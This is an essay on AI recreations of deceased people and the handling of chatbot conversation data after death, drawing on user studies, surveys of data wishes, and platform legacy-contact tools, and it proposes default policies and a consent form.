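Jack Manning, a doctoral candidate at the University of Colorado Boulder, has been studying how people respond to recreations. His family spent years raising money for a volunteer project in memory of his sister, who died more than ten years ago, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. He thought technology might make it easier to create a memorial. *Artificial resurrection* (Metzger, 2026) calls the Boulder work the first user-experience studies of recreations and quotes a researcher who had expected people to find them "creepy". The results were positive instead, Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) reported in October.

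User-experience research can show that people like something while they are using it, but not, on its own, whether they will be coping better a year later. Someone in danger of becoming dependent on a recreation might like it most of all.

The Fudan study can't show this either, because it had no comparison group and anyone who tried a recreation, found it unbearable and stopped after a week could not take part. Li and Lan add that the people they recruited online may have been unusually open to new technology. They cite earlier research in which mourners also valued the private space and the sense of connection, but say the long-term clinical effects are unclear. They worry most about people who can't disengage from the recreation or who use it to avoid facing the death.

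No controlled or long-term study of mourners who use recreations seems to exist yet. Such a study could assign some volunteers to use a recreation and others to write letters to the dead person, then compare the two groups' grief after a year or two. It could also record participants' memories at the start and check later whether they had changed. Until someone runs such a study, companies that advertise their recreations as good for grief and critics who say recreations prevent recovery both go beyond the evidence.

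### If the dead person would have refused

Suppose that Marian, before she died, told a friend that she never wanted anyone to turn her into a chatbot. Her daughter is now miserable and believes that a recreation would help, and Marian can't suffer from it.

If we can't owe the dead anything, this almost settles the matter in the daughter's favour. The main remaining objection is that living people want to know that others will respect their refusals. If we can owe the dead something, a clear refusal should count for a lot. Doctors generally don't take organs from someone who refused to donate, even though a transplant could save a life, and the comfort of a recreation is a smaller and less certain benefit.

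On the other hand, nobody thinks Marian could forbid her daughter to imagine talking to her. A private recreation made from the daughter's own texts is arguably an aid to imagination, but the system writes the replies. A person might well object to a machine speaking as her even if she doesn't mind what her daughter imagines.

Marian's daughter can also get some of the same comfort by rereading the texts, writing to her mother, or talking about her to a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be her. A company that knows about Marian's refusal should therefore decline to make the recreation. Trying to stop her daughter from making one privately would mean inspecting what a grieving woman types on her own phone, which would be worse than letting her go against her mother's wishes.

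### When the service shuts down

Companies fail or drop products, so many recreations will probably stop working while somebody still depends on them. That person could feel bereaved a second time, though nobody seems to have studied this.

A company can't owe its customers a recreation that lasts forever, and it should tell them so before they start. But it has encouraged people to rely on the service, so it should give them several months' notice before closing it, and let them save their conversations and get back the letters and recordings they supplied. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that a service might mark the end with something like a digital funeral. A chance to say goodbye is kinder than an error message, even if the ceremony may sound odd. The company should not use the threat of losing a mother again to sell a more expensive subscription.

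The company may also owe something to the dead person. If it goes bankrupt, a cloned voice and private messages could be among the few things it has left to sell. Somebody who agreed to let their family talk to a recreation has not agreed to let a buyer use their voice in advertisements. The company should delete this material once the family has had time to collect it, and its contracts should bind any buyer to do the same.

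An update can have much the same effect as a shutdown. If a developer replaces the model behind a recreation, a simulated grandmother who used to scold gently may start to sound like a customer-service agent. Seventeen of the 26 Fudan participants used Doubao, whose developer may not know which of its users are talking to a dead relative. It can't warn those users specifically, but it can announce changes to everyone, keep the old model available for a while, and make conversations easy to export. The woman with the photograph could then at least keep what her grandmother's recreation had told her about the scarf, ideally with a note that a machine wrote it.

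## How can a user decide in advance, and what should happen if they did not?

Marian's family and the developer have to guess what she wanted, because she left no instructions about her conversations. Some technology companies already let users leave instructions about other kinds of data, and in most American states those instructions override a will.

### Tools for naming someone in advance

An Apple user can name up to five *legacy contacts*, who may receive the user's data after the user dies. Each contact gets an access key. After the death, the contact sends Apple the key and a death certificate, and Apple opens an account in which the contact can read the user's emails, notes and messages for three years. Apple then permanently deletes that account. Users can't share their photos without also sharing their messages, according to Digital Death Directory's *Apple* (2026), a University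 of Manitoba page that grades the company's policy. Any one contact can also delete everything. If Marian had named both her children, her son could have erased messages that her daughter was still reading.

Google's Inactive Account Manager responds to inactivity, not to a death. Google's *About Inactive Account Manager* explains that the user chooses up to ten people and decides which data each may download. The user also sets a waiting period of 3 to 18 months, according to Digital Death Directory's *Google*. If Google sees no sign-ins, Gmail use or other activity for that long, it emails the contacts a download link. Nobody has to prove that the user has died, but a user who spends four months in hospital could come home to find that a friend has downloaded her email. Conversely, if a daughter keeps using her dead mother's phone, the account may look active and the contacts may never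 hear from Google.

On Facebook, a legacy contact can post a message on the dead user's page, update its photos and delete the account, but can't log in or read private messages (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025, *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI*). The user must have chosen the contact while alive (*From Personal Data to Digital Legacy*, 2021). Letting someone manage an account without reading it would suit a chatbot well, because Marian could then have let her daughter close the account without showing her what was in it.

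GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets users name a successor who can archive their public projects or take them over, but can't log in to the account. The successor must wait 7 days after presenting a death certificate, or 21 days after presenting an obituary, which is weaker evidence. Its rival GitLab gives a successor permanent, full access to the account, and whatever the successor does there appears under the dead user's name (GitLab's *Designate an account succession beneficiary*). GitLab's approach would be a poor model for a chatbot, because the system might mix the successor's troubles with Marian's in its stored memory.

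None of these tools clearly covers conversations with a chatbot. Apple's *Data that a Legacy Contact can access* doesn't list them. It does list iCloud backups, which might contain something a chatbot app saved on the phone, but the full transcript is normally on the developer's servers. Google doesn't explain on its help page whether users can share their Gemini chats this way. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, introduced in May 2026, is for crises and shares no transcripts. A user could therefore fill in every form that Apple and Google offer and still leave no instructions about her chatbot conversations, even if they are her most private writing.

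### What people say they want

In the largest survey with detailed results, the Japanese *Social Survey about Publicly Opened Usages of Deceased Person's Personal Data*, Nakagawa and Orita (2022) asked 2,749 people aged 18 to 79 about their email, social-media and similar accounts. For accounts in their own names, 77 per cent wanted the company to delete everything automatically after they died. The only other option was to leave the account as it was. Asked who could read what they left behind, 57 per cent answered "nobody". Only 27 per cent would let a spouse read it and 23 per cent their children, partly because some respondents had no spouse or children. For anonymous accounts, 65 per cent wanted nobody to read them.

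Very few respondents accepted anything like a recreation. Between 3.7 and 5.4 per cent would let an AI system built on their posts answer other users' questions, with the higher figure applying if the company paid them while they were alive. Among people under 30, the figure was 11 per cent. Of those who accepted the paid version, 70 per cent had also asked for automatic deletion of their real-name accounts, even though this would leave the AI system with little to work from. Nakagawa and Orita conclude that people answered the two questions independently. Respondents may also have found the AI system hard to picture, because the survey took place in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to Nakagawa's slides on the survey (2023).

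People elsewhere seem more willing to share. In an earlier survey by Orita, 68 per cent of Japanese Facebook users wanted their posts deleted, compared with an average of 50 per cent across Japan, the United States and France. When Morse and Birnhack surveyed 478 Israeli internet users in 2017, 45 per cent would allow access to everything in their accounts after death, 19 per cent to some of it, and 36 per cent to none. Van Kempen and colleagues report that most of the 1,020 Australians surveyed by Reeves and colleagues wanted some control over what happens to their data. That is a good reason to offer people a choice, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do for those who never made one.

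These surveys all asked about accounts in general or about social media, where people mostly write for an audience. More than half of Japanese respondents want nobody to read even those accounts after they die, so they would probably be no more relaxed about what they had told a chatbot in private. Anonymous accounts are probably the closest comparison, since people use them to say things they don't want connected to their names. But a lot of chatbot use is mundane, and someone who would hate her son to read about her illness may not mind him reading her conversations about soup recipes. A survey about chatbots would need to ask separately about different kinds of conversation, and also about training, which none of these surveys covered.

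There is better evidence on how much consent matters for recreations of the dead. In August 2023, 222 American adults read a story about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends are thinking of paying a company to bring her back as a "virtual android" built from her texts, recordings and pictures. When nobody knew what Catherine wanted, 11 per cent of participants thought this was socially acceptable. If her parents agreed, 27 per cent did. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the participants that Catherine had agreed while alive, and the other half that she had refused. Acceptance was 58 per cent in the first group and 3 per cent in the second.

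The experiment was small and used only one story. People might judge a daughter who wants to text with her mother more kindly than friends who order an android. But the gap between 58 and 3 per cent is too large for sampling error to explain, and it suggests that most people give the dead person's answer more weight than the family's. It also suggests that people don't think only survivors' feelings matter, since the friends in the story were equally sad in both versions.

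### Choosing a default

Only 6 per cent of the Israeli respondents had set up Google's or Facebook's tool. Even if ten times that share of a chatbot company's users set up a similar tool, the company's default would still apply to the other 40 per cent. By default, the company could delete the conversations after a period, keep them sealed, release them to the personal representative, or decide case by case.

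Suppose 1,000 users left no instructions and felt about their chats the way the Japanese respondents felt about accounts in their own names.

| Default | Users it would go against | Can anyone undo the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after a period | About 230, who wanted the account left as it was | No |
| Keep sealed forever | About 770, who wanted deletion | Yes, by deleting or opening the record later |
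| Release to the personal representative | At least 570, who wanted no readers | No |
| Leave it to the developer | Nobody can know in advance | Only if the developer chose to keep the record closed |

Releasing the conversations would go against the wishes of 570 in every 1,000 users. The true figure is probably higher, because a man who would have let his wife read his chats may have a son or a bank as his executor. The Israeli figures appear to show much more support for access, but releasing everything would still go against the wishes of 550 in every 1,000, made up of 360 who wanted no access and 190 who wanted only some of their conversations shared.

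A defender of access could correctly reply that sealing does even worse in Israel, where 640 in every 1,000 people would have allowed somebody to read at least part of their accounts. But allowing something is different from wanting it. A woman who wouldn't mind her husband reading her emails loses little if he never does, while someone who wanted no readers loses what she cared about if her accounts are opened.

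Deletion goes against the wishes of the fewest people in the table. But the Japanese survey didn't offer a locked account, so some of the 770 might have accepted one. Deletion also hurts survivors in ways that are hard to repair. *Who Acts When the User Is Gone?* (2026) analysed 800 Reddit posts about digital affairs after a death and found that data loss was the main risk in 49 per cent, about three times the share for financial loss. People who ask for help online are not typical, and their worries don't show what the dead wanted. Still, quickly deleting everything by default would make their most common problem worse.

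If a user leaves no instructions, the developer currently more or less decides what happens. Microsoft used to let families recover a dead relative's account data by presenting a death certificate. It later dropped the procedure without a public announcement, according to Bennett and Bennett. A user who left no written instructions because they relied on that procedure would have had no warning.

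The best default is still to seal the conversations first and delete them later, though a wait of one year may be too short. Three years, the period Apple gives legacy contacts, would let most families learn that a record exists and ask for it. The developer could pause that period while a court, a coroner or an independent reviewer considered a request. The 230 users who wanted their accounts to stay would eventually lose them, and historians would lose a source unless users could choose to leave their chats to an archive. But sealing the conversations forever would mean storing most people's secrets against their wishes.

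The seal should apply to the developer as well. It would be strange to tell Marian's son that her account is closed out of respect for her privacy while engineers prepare what she said about her illness for the next training run. In Japan, 86 per cent of respondents thought that even heirs shouldn't make money from a dead person's data if the person had left no clear wishes, and a company seems to have a weaker claim to do so than an heir.

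For recreations, the default should be no. Asked to imagine themselves as Catherine, 59 per cent of the American participants were against their own recreation and 28 per cent were for it. The study includes a simple model of what follows. Let *b* be what a person would gain from being recreated, which is negative if she dislikes the idea, and let *e* be the trouble of recording her choice:

- If the default is no, she asks for a recreation only when b > e.
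- If the default is yes, she objects only when b < −e.

Someone who mildly dislikes the idea, with *b* between −e and 0, would therefore be recreated under a default of yes, because objecting wasn't worth the effort. Someone who mildly likes it would miss out under a default of no. Since most people are opposed, a default of yes would probably make more mistakes, though that depends on how many people have only mild feelings, which the survey didn't establish. Its mistakes would also be worse, because a company can still make a recreation later if it turns out the person wanted one and the material survives, but nobody can make a daughter forget what a recreation has told her.

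### Three principles that can conflict

Van Kempen and colleagues propose three principles for the data of dead users. The *right to be forgotten* would let people choose to have their data deleted after they die or after a period of inactivity. Once someone, preferably a legacy contact, had verified the death, the company would have 30 days to delete the data and a similar period to remove the data's influence from its models. *Inheritance* would let people pass their rights to heirs, who could have the data deleted, receive it, or be paid its value without seeing it. *Purpose limits* would apply to data that people donate for research or other public benefit. The company would have to explain the intended use, protect the dead person's reputation and family, and avoid uses such as targeted advertising or political persuasion.

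Each principle is reasonable, but a company couldn't always follow all three. If a woman donates her chats to medical research and leaves her other rights to her son, he might cancel the gift by using his inherited right to delete the chats. Paying heirs without showing them the data would keep Marian's secret from her son, but it would also give him a reason to approve uses she would have hated. And a company that had to delete data within 30 days could destroy the evidence before a family found out that a chatbot was involved in the death.

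The suggested time limits for donated data have the same technical problem as unlearning. A user could agree to, say, five years of use, after which the company would need a new agreement or have to delete the data. A user who gives permission for a limited time should be told that, for training, the limit can only keep the data out of new models.

One way to settle most of these conflicts is to give priority to the user's most specific instruction. For example, a user's decision to donate certain chats to research would override a general transfer of rights to a son. Limits on what the data can be used for should bind anyone who receives it, including heirs, and an heir should get the conversations only if the user chose that. The data would be deleted last, after a pause for legal claims.

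### What a chatbot's own form should ask

A single box marked "share my data after I die" would be nearly useless, because permission to read the data doesn't include permission to train an AI on it or to recreate the user from it. The form needs a separate question for each use.

| Question | Possible answers | If the user skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read my conversations? | Nobody, or named people, for all chats or only some | Nobody, except where the estate, a court or a coroner has a specific need |
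| May the developer train on them? | Yes, no, or yes except for chats about subjects such as health and family | No new training on intimate chats |
| May anyone recreate me from them? | No, or yes for named people, in private, until a chosen date | No |
| When should the developer delete them? | After a short wait, after a longer period, or never, with a gift to an archive | After three years under seal |

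The answer about reading should also cover stored memory. Users should also be able to mark individual conversations to be passed on or deleted. Marian might then have left her daughter the recipes and the holiday plans, and asked the developer to delete everything about the illness. The form couldn't settle everything, because Marian can waive only her own privacy, not her brother's.

Sign-up is a bad time to ask, because a new user has nothing to protect yet and will click whatever lets her start chatting. It would be better to ask after a few months of use and remind her every year, in case she has divorced the person she named. The developer should leave every box unticked and ask the user to confirm her answers. This matters especially in the American states where the form would override her will, because she could undo the will with a hurried click.

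Some people will give their instructions to the chatbot instead. If a user types "delete this if I die", the chatbot should offer to open the form and explain why the message alone may not be enough. If she never completes the form, the message is still good evidence of what she wanted, and the developer should follow it if a relative or reviewer points it out.

### Confirming that the user has died

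The developer should ask for more evidence that a user has died before it does something it can't reverse. Locking an account is easy to reverse, so an obituary, or a long silence followed by several unanswered emails, should be enough.

Releasing or deleting conversations needs stronger proof. The developer could require a death certificate, plus an access key like Apple's from anyone who wants to read the conversations. It should also write to the user's own address and wait a few weeks so that a living user can object. GitHub also waits before it hands over projects. These checks would stop a jealous ex-husband from using a false obituary in a local paper to read or delete the user's conversations.

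They would also stop some honest people. Apple can't replace a lost key, so a widow who can't find hers has to seek access another way. A chatbot company could let users name a second contact or leave a copy of the key with their will. If every copy is lost, the developer should keep the conversations sealed while the widow asks a court for access, and shouldn't let the three years run out before the court rules.
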